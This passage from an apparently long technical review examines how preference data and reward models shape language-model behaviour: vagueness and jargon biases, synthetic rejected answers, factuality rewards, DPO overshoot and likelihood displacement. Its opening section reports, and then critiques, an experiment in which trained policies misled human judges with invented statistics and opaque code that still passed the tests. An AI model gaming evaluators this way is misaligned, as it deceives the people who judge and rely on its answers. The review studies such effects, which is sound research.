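| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
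| Passages, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model sometimes supported a wrong choice with invented statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became harder to read but still passed the tests that the judges wrote. Wen and colleagues contrasted this with earlier experiments that had deliberately provoked misleading behaviour. Other researchers often cited the result as a case of such behaviour arising naturally.

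Researchers who later examined the published code questioned that description. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to 482 during policy training, so the policy usually lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could assess whether an argument sounded right but not whether it matched the story. When the researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy learned to pick the same option, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

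The critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to a policy that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full passage again, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the poor accuracy, but the choice of model or prompt also mattered. The critics did not repeat the human study to test whether people would still find the new policy's mistakes convincing.

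In reply, the original team argued that cutting off long texts is common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to avoid it. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree. The critics object that the paper mentioned neither limitation, and that human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help, such as verified quotations.

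The original experiment still shows what can happen when a reward model cannot check facts, but it is much weaker evidence about RLHF in general because developers would normally give both models the text they need. The programming result has faced less scrutiny. The software cut off about 30% of the programming problem descriptions, but the critics did not retrain that model and doubted that the missing text explained most of the effect.

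## 2024 to 2026: Vague answers and missing detail

A language model can also avoid obvious mistakes by making few checkable claims. "Exercise supports health" is harder to refute than a figure for how far exercise lowers blood pressure. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may therefore penalise vague statements less. Specific claims would then be more common among the rejected answers.

Even a small effect of this kind could make a model much vaguer. Suppose raters reject the specific answer in a fifth of comparisons because they notice a mistake in it, and otherwise have no preference between vague and specific answers. Raters would then choose the vague answer in that fifth and in half of the rest, or 60% in total. A reward model that can't detect the mistakes would give vagueness a weight of 0.405. At β = 0.1, the share of vague answers would rise from 50% to 98%.

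### How reward models score vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five traits: vagueness, jargon, length, list structure and sycophancy. For each trait, they made one counterfactual pair for each of 100 questions, using GPT-4o for both rewrites. The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, where readers need specifics. The two versions were about the same length, but the vague one touched on many aspects of the topic while the specific one went deeper into a single aspect.

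Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the traits. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, which makes the human judgments of vagueness less independent.

They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the version with the trait a higher score. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model disagrees with the human majority. An ideal reward model would have zero miscalibration, and its skew would match the rate at which people prefer the trait, which need not be 50%.

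The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference dataset. On average, the models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Across all five traits, the models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time.

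The reward models preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 20.9%. The problem was that the reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon on average, whereas people disliked it. If the reward models and people had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 48% of pairs. They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept.

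For lists, the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people preferred it, and miscalibration was only about 15%. The reward models and people also favored the sycophantic version at similar overall rates, but often in different pairs, so they disagreed on about 40% of pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people.

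The preference for vague answers may be partly due to their layout. In the published example, the vague answer has eight labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific answer is continuous prose. Reward models with such a strong bias towards lists might score the vague answer higher for its structure. Comparing both answers in the same format would have tested this.

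They looked for the source of these biases in the training data and found that lists and, to a lesser degree, jargon were more common in the chosen answers. On the counterfactual pairs, the correlation between each trait and the verdicts averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. They concluded that reward models can turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

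This explanation fits jargon better than vagueness. Vagueness had about the same correlation with human labels in the training data as in the new pairs, where people favored vague answers much less than the reward models did. The labels are therefore little evidence that raters had rewarded vagueness. The reward models may have picked up their preference for vague answers from a related trait or from the language models they started from.

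Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train any policies, so their work does not show whether a reward model that scores the vague version higher in 61% of pairs would make a policy vaguer. Other differences between answers might outweigh the effect.

### Repairs that add rejected answers

The same researchers tried to remove the biases by manufacturing negative data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and left the chosen answer alone. They then trained the reward models further on between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per trait, with some ordinary pairs added for lists and jargon. The changes are in percentage points:

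| Trait | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The reward models did clearly better on vagueness and jargon, and their average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Since the new pairs kept the original chosen answers, the results suggest that adding a trait to rejected answers can lower a reward model's score for that trait. But the comparison is with the reward models before the extra training. Training them further on the same pairs without the rewriting would have been a better control.

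Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, but both intervals include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection. The reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery slightly weaker, so there was no excess to remove. In the manufactured pairs, as in the planted formatting pairs, the same version always wins, so the reward model can't learn from them when to stop adjusting.

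Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, had built a larger set of synthetic rejected answers. They wanted to correct the biases of models that judge answers, including what they call concreteness bias, the tendency to trust an answer because it contains citations, numbers or technical terms. GPT-4 struggled to write wrong answers with a specified bias, so they asked for errors instead and used two methods:

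- For 3,062 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a question similar to the original and then answered the new question. This polished but off-topic reply became the rejected answer to the original question. The chosen answer came from a weaker model or an existing data set.
- For 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original question with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. In one example, a description of the kookaburra is sound except that it makes the bird a native of Korea.

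Park and colleagues discarded the examples that two existing judge models both got right. The remaining rejected answers tended to be fluent and detailed, mostly in GPT-4's style, while the chosen answers came from a variety of models. The researchers acknowledge that this collection "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and recommend it only as a supplement to other data.

They used these pairs to retrain FsfairX, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues later tested for formatting biases. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. On a small handmade test of biases, it scored the right answer above a long wrong one in 14 of 17 cases, up from seven. But on questions where a familiar fact or saying conflicts with what the user asked for, it fell from 11 correct out of 12 to seven. Before retraining, it had scored the right answer above a concrete but wrong one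 in all 14 cases, so it had no concreteness bias to correct. After retraining, it failed one of them.

Formatting preferences changed too, although nobody had targeted them. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each reward model preferred the version of an answer with a given trait:

| Trait | FsfairX | After retraining on OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
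| Emojis | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |

With 200 pairs per trait, the rise for lists is too large to be chance. It's less certain that the synthetic rejected answers caused it. Park and colleagues trained a second reward model on part of FsfairX's original data plus the synthetic pairs, then merged its weights with those of FsfairX. A merged model trained without the synthetic pairs would have shown how much of the change came from them.

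The OffsetBias pairs also went into other data sets. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) lists all 8,504 of them in its collection of about 80,000 pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models trained on the second version of that collection. In about a tenth of the training pairs, therefore, the rejected answer may have been detailed but wrong. Those pairs could have contributed to the reward models' preference for vague answers, but nobody has retrained the models without them to find out.

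### Policies that lose detail when errors cost reward

Experiments on factual accuracy show policies losing detail, but most do not involve a bias learned from preference data. When a reward penalises only errors, a policy that is often wrong can score better by making fewer claims. Such a reward does not score a vague answer above a specific one in which every claim is right, as a biased reward model would.

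Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used an especially strict reward. A long answer earned one point if a judge model could verify every claim in it and zero otherwise. They also subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers that gave little information, and removed the KL penalty.

This favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with 22 claims is entirely correct 10% of the time, and one with 11 claims 31% of the time. Halving the number of claims raises the expected reward by 0.21 points, which is more than the largest possible penalty for leaving things out.

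The number of claims per answer fell sharply. For Qwen3-4B it went from 16.6 to 5.2 on biographies and from 22.6 to 11.2 on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs. For MiMo-7B it went from 19.7 to 9.6 and from 23.3 to 15.9. Combining these counts with the published accuracy of the claims gives the number of right and wrong claims per answer:

| | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
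|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 | 11.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 2.3 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 1.5 |

On biographies, the policies mostly dropped false claims, partly by declining to answer; the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. On LongFact, however, Qwen's answers had, on average, 9.5 fewer correct claims and only 1.9 fewer wrong ones. Few readers would want to lose that much correct detail to avoid so few errors, but it makes sense when a single error reduces the reward to zero.

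The loss depended on the details of training. When the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning, Qwen's correct claims rose to 6.1 on biographies and fell only to 14.3 on LongFact. When the policy was rewarded for making as many claims as the original model, its answers regained some detail, but their accuracy was the lowest of any method tried. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference reward model to its factuality reward to maintain answer quality, but this can bring back any biases that model has.

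A reward for the proportion of correct claims has a different effect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, to reason before answering. They first used SFT on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each question, then continued with either DPO or GRPO. The averages are over six tests, with GPT-4o judging how often the trained model's answer was better than the original's:

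| Policy | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The largest loss of detail came from SFT, which uses no rejected answers. Selecting the most accurate answers probably meant selecting less detailed ones, although the policy was also learning a new format at this stage.

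For DPO, the researchers chose pairs with a large gap in accuracy but required the two answers to differ in length by no more than about 10%. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and without this restriction DPO produced much shorter answers. The policy can learn from such pairs to write shorter answers as well as to make fewer errors. The published results do not include the number of claims the policies made without the length restriction, so the size of this effect is unclear.

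GRPO increased detail even when the reward measured only accuracy, and the formula helps to explain why. The reward was the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. The extra one was there to avoid division by zero, but it also slightly favours longer answers. If 80% of claims are supported, an answer with five claims earns 0.67 and one with twenty earns 0.76.

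But the extra facts were not always useful. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of Wildes's work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This answer would score as detailed by a count of supported claims, although almost none of it is about Wildes. The win rate in the table fell to 43.5% when accuracy was the only reward, and recovered when the researchers also rewarded answers that a judge preferred to the original model's.

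Preference pairs based on accuracy do not always reduce detail. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on several kinds of pairs. For the factuality pairs, they sampled four answers to a question, chose the one with the largest share of correct facts and rejected the one with the smallest. The table shows the average number of facts per biography:

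| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for factuality | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for following instructions | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Full FLAME method | 25.9 | 28.5 |

DPO for factuality alone removed 1.3 correct facts and 2.9 wrong ones per biography. On a set of general factual questions, correct facts rose from 16.7 to 17.5, while wrong ones fell from 29.0 to 19.0. The full method combined both kinds of pairs with SFT on the model's own answers to factual questions, and produced more correct facts than ordinary SFT. The resulting model still wrote less about people on whom it probably had little information, such as Marianne McAndrew, which looks more like a sensible response to missing knowledge than a general habit of vagueness.

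In a pilot experiment, training a smaller Llama 2 model to prefer more accurate biographies made its own biographies less accurate. The chosen biographies came from a version of the model that could look up documents, and the rejected ones came from the same model without documents. After DPO, the model wrote 34.9 wrong facts per biography, up from 23.7, and slightly fewer correct ones. Lin and colleagues think it had learned to supply details that it didn't know. The rejected biographies contained what the model could write without documents, so training pushed it away from its own knowledge.

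Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reran five training methods on the same version of Llama 3.1 and tested the resulting models the same way. Before training, the model made 27.6 claims per biography, and web searches supported 12.0 of them. FLAME reduced this to 23.5 claims, with 10.6 supported, and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reduced it to 25.4, with 10.1 supported. The share of supported claims barely changed, so both models lost detail without becoming more accurate. A third method, FAITH, trained the model to imitate short reference answers, and its biographies shrank to an average of 0.6 claims.

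The original improvements may still be real, because the researchers trained small add-on adapters instead of whole models, ran each method once, and used only a tenth of the published training steps for the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They also found that preference or reinforcement training changed little after SFT, which they think had already set the length and format of the answers. As in the earlier experiment, most of the lost detail may therefore have come from SFT, which doesn't use rejected answers.

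In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) offer more direct evidence about rejected answers. They first trained a model on documents containing new facts, then used DPO to help it recall them. Each pair had a reference answer as the chosen answer and the model's own reply to the same question as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected replies agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in style, including length. Ordinary DPO still lowered the probability of these replies, and accuracy did not improve. If the reference answers are terse, this training also teaches the model to leave out correct explanations.

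To fix this, the researchers used a judge model to find the pairs whose rejected answer was factually correct, and swapped the labels in those pairs. If p is the share of pairs with a real error, each swapped pair gets a weight of p / (1 − p), and each unswapped pair a weight of 1. With p = 1/3, the swapped pairs have a weight of 1/2, so their initial push away from the reference style (2/3 × 1/2) equals the unswapped pairs' push towards it (1/3 × 1). Accuracy then improved with the same reference answers. This suggests that rejecting correct answers had done harm, but the swap also turned those answers into chosen ones, and the researchers added a separate term to keep their probability from falling. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer rejecting them.

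## 2025: Experiments that change only the rejected answer

Geng and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment than one that swaps labels. They varied the number of bold section headings in the rejected answers and kept it fixed in the chosen ones.

They took prompts from an SFT data set and added a request for bold sections. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, wrote all the training answers under instructions to include exactly two, three or nine sections, and the researchers checked the counts automatically. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the sections in its answers to new prompts:

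| Training | Sections in chosen answers | Sections in rejected answers | Sections written after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

DPO hardly changed the model when both answers in each pair had three sections. When the rejected answers had two, the model wrote almost fourteen times as many sections as before. The chosen answers had three sections in both runs, so their section count can't explain the difference. Imitating the chosen answers alone lowered the count to 4.4, because three is fewer than the model usually wrote. This is essentially the test proposed earlier for data set A, in which researchers edit the rejected answers to remove the imbalance and check whether the habit disappears.

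The comparison may not isolate the number of sections, because the model wrote each answer separately and answers with three sections may also have been longer or more thorough than answers with two. The researchers tuned the learning rate and beta on validation prompts, and if they kept the settings that gave the most sections, 81.1 is close to the maximum. The prompts asked for bold sections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would spread to requests that don't ask for them.

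### Why the policy overshot its examples

In one published example, a model was asked about a tour guide's route. Its answer had five bold sections before training and 89 afterwards, when nearly every word was in bold.

No answer in those pairs had more than three sections. Pan and colleagues' formula for the end point of DPO uses the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies, so it makes no prediction for an answer with 80 sections, for which both frequencies are zero. The result depends on how the network generalises from comparisons of three sections with two.

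Suppose the policy learns that every extra section improves an answer. If the number of sections before training follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of 5.9, and training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor f for each section, the new mean is 5.9 × f. Nothing in this calculation makes the policy stop at three sections. A factor of about 13.7 gives roughly 81 sections, and a factor of 0.19 gives the 1.1 sections that the reversed pairs produced.

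Geng and colleagues prove something similar for a much simpler learner, a classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of θ · x, where x describes the question and θ is a list of weights. A student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, θ_c, to those of a worse one, θ_r. With labels of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the update from one question is proportional to

(label from θ_c − label from θ_r) × x

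This is zero whenever the teachers agree, and it doesn't depend on the student's own weights. On average, training therefore moves the student along a straight line:

θ = θ_start + λ(θ_c − θ_r)

Both teachers' weights are scaled to length one, and λ grows as training continues. The student moves in the direction of the difference between the teachers and doesn't stop when it reaches the better one. This is how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, and how training a model to prefer three bold sections over two can lead it to write 81. DPO itself weakens the update from pairs that the policy already separates well, but in the bold-section experiment this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the overshoot.

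The difference between the teachers also includes things that have nothing to do with being right. Let a be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the correct ones. The student starts to improve if

(a_c − a_r)(1 − a_start²) − a_start × overlap > 0

The overlap measures how closely the irrelevant part of the difference between the teachers aligns with the student's existing errors. If the teachers' errors are random, the overlap is close to zero when there are many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of such teachers, one right 70% of the time and the other 60%, would help a student that is right 80% of the time. But stylistic differences between two language models aren't random. If the weaker model consistently writes plainer text, every pair of answers pushes the student towards more formatting.

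The contrast may not be the only cause of the overshoot, since SFT on answers with nine sections also overshot, to 24.6. The researchers do not explain this.

### Rejected answers from a weaker model

The bold sections were a simple test of a more practical idea, that a model could learn what makes an answer better from two mediocre answers. Geng and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of a three-billion-parameter model from the same family. This raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 63.2. The model could already produce the chosen answers, so the small gain must have come from their contrast with the rejected ones.

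The full recipe had larger effects. The researchers started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. A Qwen model with three billion parameters, which averaged 57.5, wrote the chosen answers, and one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which was made with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. The recipe was later used to make Dolci, a data set for training Olmo 3.

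The gain depended on the gap between the two models. The researchers paired seven sizes of Qwen in all 21 ways and had GPT-4o score a sample of answers from one to five. Benchmark results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. But these benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and the two models also differ in style:

| Chosen and rejected source | Tokens per chosen answer | Tokens per rejected answer |
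|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 709 | 777 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 777 | 1,318 |
| Llama, 3 billion over 1 billion | 779 | 1,041 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 444 | 441 |

The rejected answers were longer on average and had a less varied vocabulary. The researchers suspect that small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A few of these repetitive answers could raise the average even if most rejected answers were shorter than the chosen ones. This may be why Curci and colleagues, who discarded truncated answers, found instead that the chosen answer was usually the longer one.

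The researchers also found Qwen pairs that would train a model in the opposite direction on length. Asked whether "thrifty" describes a man who haggled over a used car, the smaller model replied only "Yes", while the larger one said yes and justified its answer. On questions of fact, the larger model's answers sometimes had more detail and structure. A policy trained on such pairs could learn to explain things that need no explanation. The researchers picked these examples by hand. They did not count how many such pairs there were or measure whether the trained model became wordier or used more lists.

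They did measure one side effect, on safety. The larger of the two Qwen models is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. It resisted 57.6% of attempts on average, against 71.1% for the smaller one, which wrote the rejected answers. After training, Tülu's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%, compared with 79.1% after training on the original preference data. The researchers suggest that Tülu picked up the difference in safety between the Qwen models too. But its resistance also fell, to 82.0%, when the chosen answers came from the more resistant of two Llama models, so the Qwen models' difference in safety can explain only part of the drop.

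A relabelling experiment affected answer length more directly. When GPT-4o chose between the two Qwen answers, it picked the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 than the policy trained on the rule that the larger model always wins. Both policies learned from the same answers, so the difference came from which ones were labelled rejected. The researchers attribute it to GPT-4o's preference for long answers.

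### Does it matter how bad the rejected answers are?

Pan and colleagues argue that chosen answers largely determine how well DPO works. They started from the same Tülu model, collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied one side of the pairs at a time. On 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Quality of the answer that varied | Best answer always chosen, rejected answer varied | Worst answer always rejected, chosen answer varied |
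|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen answers moved the win rate by almost 11 points, compared with about three for changing the rejected ones. Better chosen answers also widen the quality gap within each pair, so the researchers ran a further comparison that kept this gap roughly constant. Better chosen answers still added seven to nine points, while widening the gap without changing the chosen answers added about one.

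The rejected answers still had some influence. The researchers report no consistent trend, but on UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five benchmarks improved at every step as the rejected answers got worse. This pattern did not appear on a smaller data set.

Their mathematical argument concerns a version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy writes new rejected answers throughout training. The usual update is

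β × s × (∇ ln π(chosen) − ∇ ln π(rejected))

Here π is the policy's probability, ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase the quantity after it, and s is a number between zero and one that is larger for pairs the policy ranks wrongly. When β is small, s stays close to one half. The average of ∇ ln π over the policy's own answers is always zero, because probabilities must add up to one and so cannot all rise together. The rejected answers' contributions therefore almost cancel out, leaving ordinary imitation of the chosen answers plus a weak KL penalty. This version scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen answers.

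This result also suggests why the bold-section policy kept adding sections. Its rejected answers always had two sections, however many the policy wrote. If they had come from the current policy, they would have had about three once the policy's answers did, and the contrast with the chosen answers would have disappeared.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the rejected answers. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio π(chosen) / π(rejected), so training can keep reducing it by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. The loss is also more sensitive to small probabilities, because its slope with respect to each probability is proportional to one divided by that probability. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4, the slope is four times as steep for a rejected answer with a probability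 of 0.1, and 400 times as steep for one with a probability of 0.001.

That comparison overstates the imbalance because training changes the network's parameters instead of setting probabilities directly, and the DPO update above gives the logarithms of the two probabilities equal and opposite weight. The experiment is more persuasive. Training a small Qwen model with DPO made both answers less likely, especially the rejected one. However, the researchers trained it for 100 passes through 1% of UltraFeedback, far more repetition than usual.

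The proposed remedy replaces π(rejected) in the loss with the average of its current and starting values. Reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero can then at most double the ratio, and any further increase has to come from making the chosen answer more probable. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score rose from 25.3 to 27.2 for the small model and from 72.7 to 74.3 for the seven-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from one run.

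The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Pan's formula describes a policy trained on data in which any answer can be either chosen or rejected. If a prompt has only one pair, the rejected answer never appears among the chosen ones, and the formula also gives it a probability of zero. For answers that are neither chosen nor rejected, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Most real data sets have few pairs per prompt, so training often involves answers for which the formula is undefined.

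Neither argument is about accidental traits. Suppose that an answer's quality and its use of bold text are independent of each other, among both chosen and rejected answers. The ratio in Pan's formula then splits into two factors:

(quality among chosen / quality among rejected) × (bold among chosen / bold among rejected)

Each term is the frequency of a given level of quality or of bold text. Replacing the rejected answers with much worse ones that use bold equally often changes the first factor but not the second. It can therefore be true both that benchmark scores barely moved when Pan and colleagues varied quality and that a habit changed enormously when Geng and colleagues varied a trait in answers that were probably of similar quality. The separation between quality and style isn't perfect, because Pan and colleagues ranked answers with a reward model, which may favor some styles over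 others.

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, give an intuitive reason why good rejected answers do little harm. Most questions have many good answers, so making a few of them less likely leaves plenty of others. But if the chosen answer is poor, making it more likely takes probability away from all the good ones. This argument is reasonable for isolated answers but fails when the rejected answers share a trait. If most of the good rejected answers open with a caveat, training can make caveats rarer everywhere, and the remaining alternatives are those without caveats.

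Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work out what the rejected answers should look like. If the chosen answers come from the starting policy, DPO reaches a desired target policy when the rejected answers follow

starting probability × (starting probability / target probability)^β

up to a constant. Rejected answers should therefore overrepresent whatever the target policy is supposed to do less. If developers want to leave an independent trait as it is, its starting and target probabilities are equal, and the trait should be exactly as common among the rejected answers as among the chosen ones. The formula requires developers to know the target policy already, so it is more useful as a standard for checking data than as a recipe.

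### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of a rejected answer must raise the probability of something else, but not necessarily of the chosen answer. Training can reduce the loss while making the chosen answers less likely on average, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the probability goes to answers that mean the same thing as the chosen ones.

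They produced the harmful kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and DPO trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never". In a one-billion-parameter model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely. An eight-billion-parameter Llama trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted towards "No", "Never" and "Maybe".

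A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Suppose there is only one number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To prefer "No" to "Never", the model moves its internal state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. Each word's score then changes in proportion to its own number, so "Never" loses the most, "No" also loses and "Yes" gains:

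| | Before | After moving two units |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 86.4% |
| No | 85% | 13.5% |
| Never | 5% | 0.1% |

The model has learned the preference in the data, since "No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 126 times as likely. But it now usually gives a third answer, which the data doesn't compare with any other.

The chosen answer tends to lose more probability when the network represents the two answers similarly. Razin and colleagues developed a score for this similarity and used it to find the pairs that contributed most to the loss of probability. When they trained a Llama chat model to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the preferred answers were refusals. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. For researchers who study quirks, two answers that differ in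 only one trait are ideal for identifying a cause, but the network is also likely to represent them similarly, so training on them may have side effects.

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that appears in no pair. As the rise in the probability of "Yes" shows, this can't hold for a real language model, because it computes the probabilities of all answers from shared parameters.

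Similarity isn't the only cause. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a squeezing effect that comes from how language models turn scores into probabilities. When training pushes one option down, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The likeliest option therefore gains the most and can take probability from all the rest. Here is one large step against an option that was already unlikely, with no push on a chosen answer:

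| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Second | 20.0% | 13.9% |
| Third | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The rejected option started with a probability of only 1%, yet the most likely option gained ten percentage points. If the chosen answer was in second or third place, it would also become less likely unless the upward push on it made up for this. Ren and Sutherland found that every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO. They suggest that the probability moves to whatever was already most likely, which could explain why some models start repeating phrases. They caution that the effect is more complicated than in the simple case when the upward and downward pushes both act on whole sentences.

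Squeezing is strongest when the policy would rarely have written the rejected answer, as with answers from a much weaker model. DPO pushes the rejected answer down less once it has separated it from the chosen one, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, finds that this reduction is often too small when the rejected answer is obviously bad. Squeezing could therefore give a policy a verbal tic that is no more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, in which case counting traits in the data would not reveal the cause.

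The chosen and rejected answers can also both be better than what the policy writes. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model paired with answers from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter models, Tülu's benchmark results got worse and both answers became less likely. They suspect that training had pushed the policy away from good behaviour. Won and colleagues suggest that probabilities may also fall because preferences about many qualities at once lead the policy to spread its probability over more answers. Methods such as *DPO-Shift* (2025) aim to limit the fall.

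### What a separate reward model would change

A reward model trained on the bold-section pairs should also learn to favour extra sections, because the chosen answers have three and the rejected answers have two. If both had three, the pairs would not teach this preference. Whether a policy trained with this reward model would write 81 sections depends on how the model scores text in which almost every word is bold. In RLHF the policy's own answers are scored during training, so a low score for such text would stop the habit from growing. Geng and colleagues did not run an RLHF version of the experiment.

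Likelihood displacement occurs in DPO and related methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities for the answers in the data. Training a reward model does not change the policy. If the policy later starts to say "Yes", the reward model scores that answer, so it can be corrected. But the reward model could still make the underlying mistake. In the one-number example, a reward model that learned to score "No" above "Never" by giving higher numbers higher scores would give "Yes" the highest score.

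The squeezing effect can arise in any method that lowers the probability of particular answers, including PPO and GRPO. It should usually be weaker in those two, because they train on answers the policy has just generated, which are rarely very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a way to identify harmful tokens before each update. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it doesn't change the policy.

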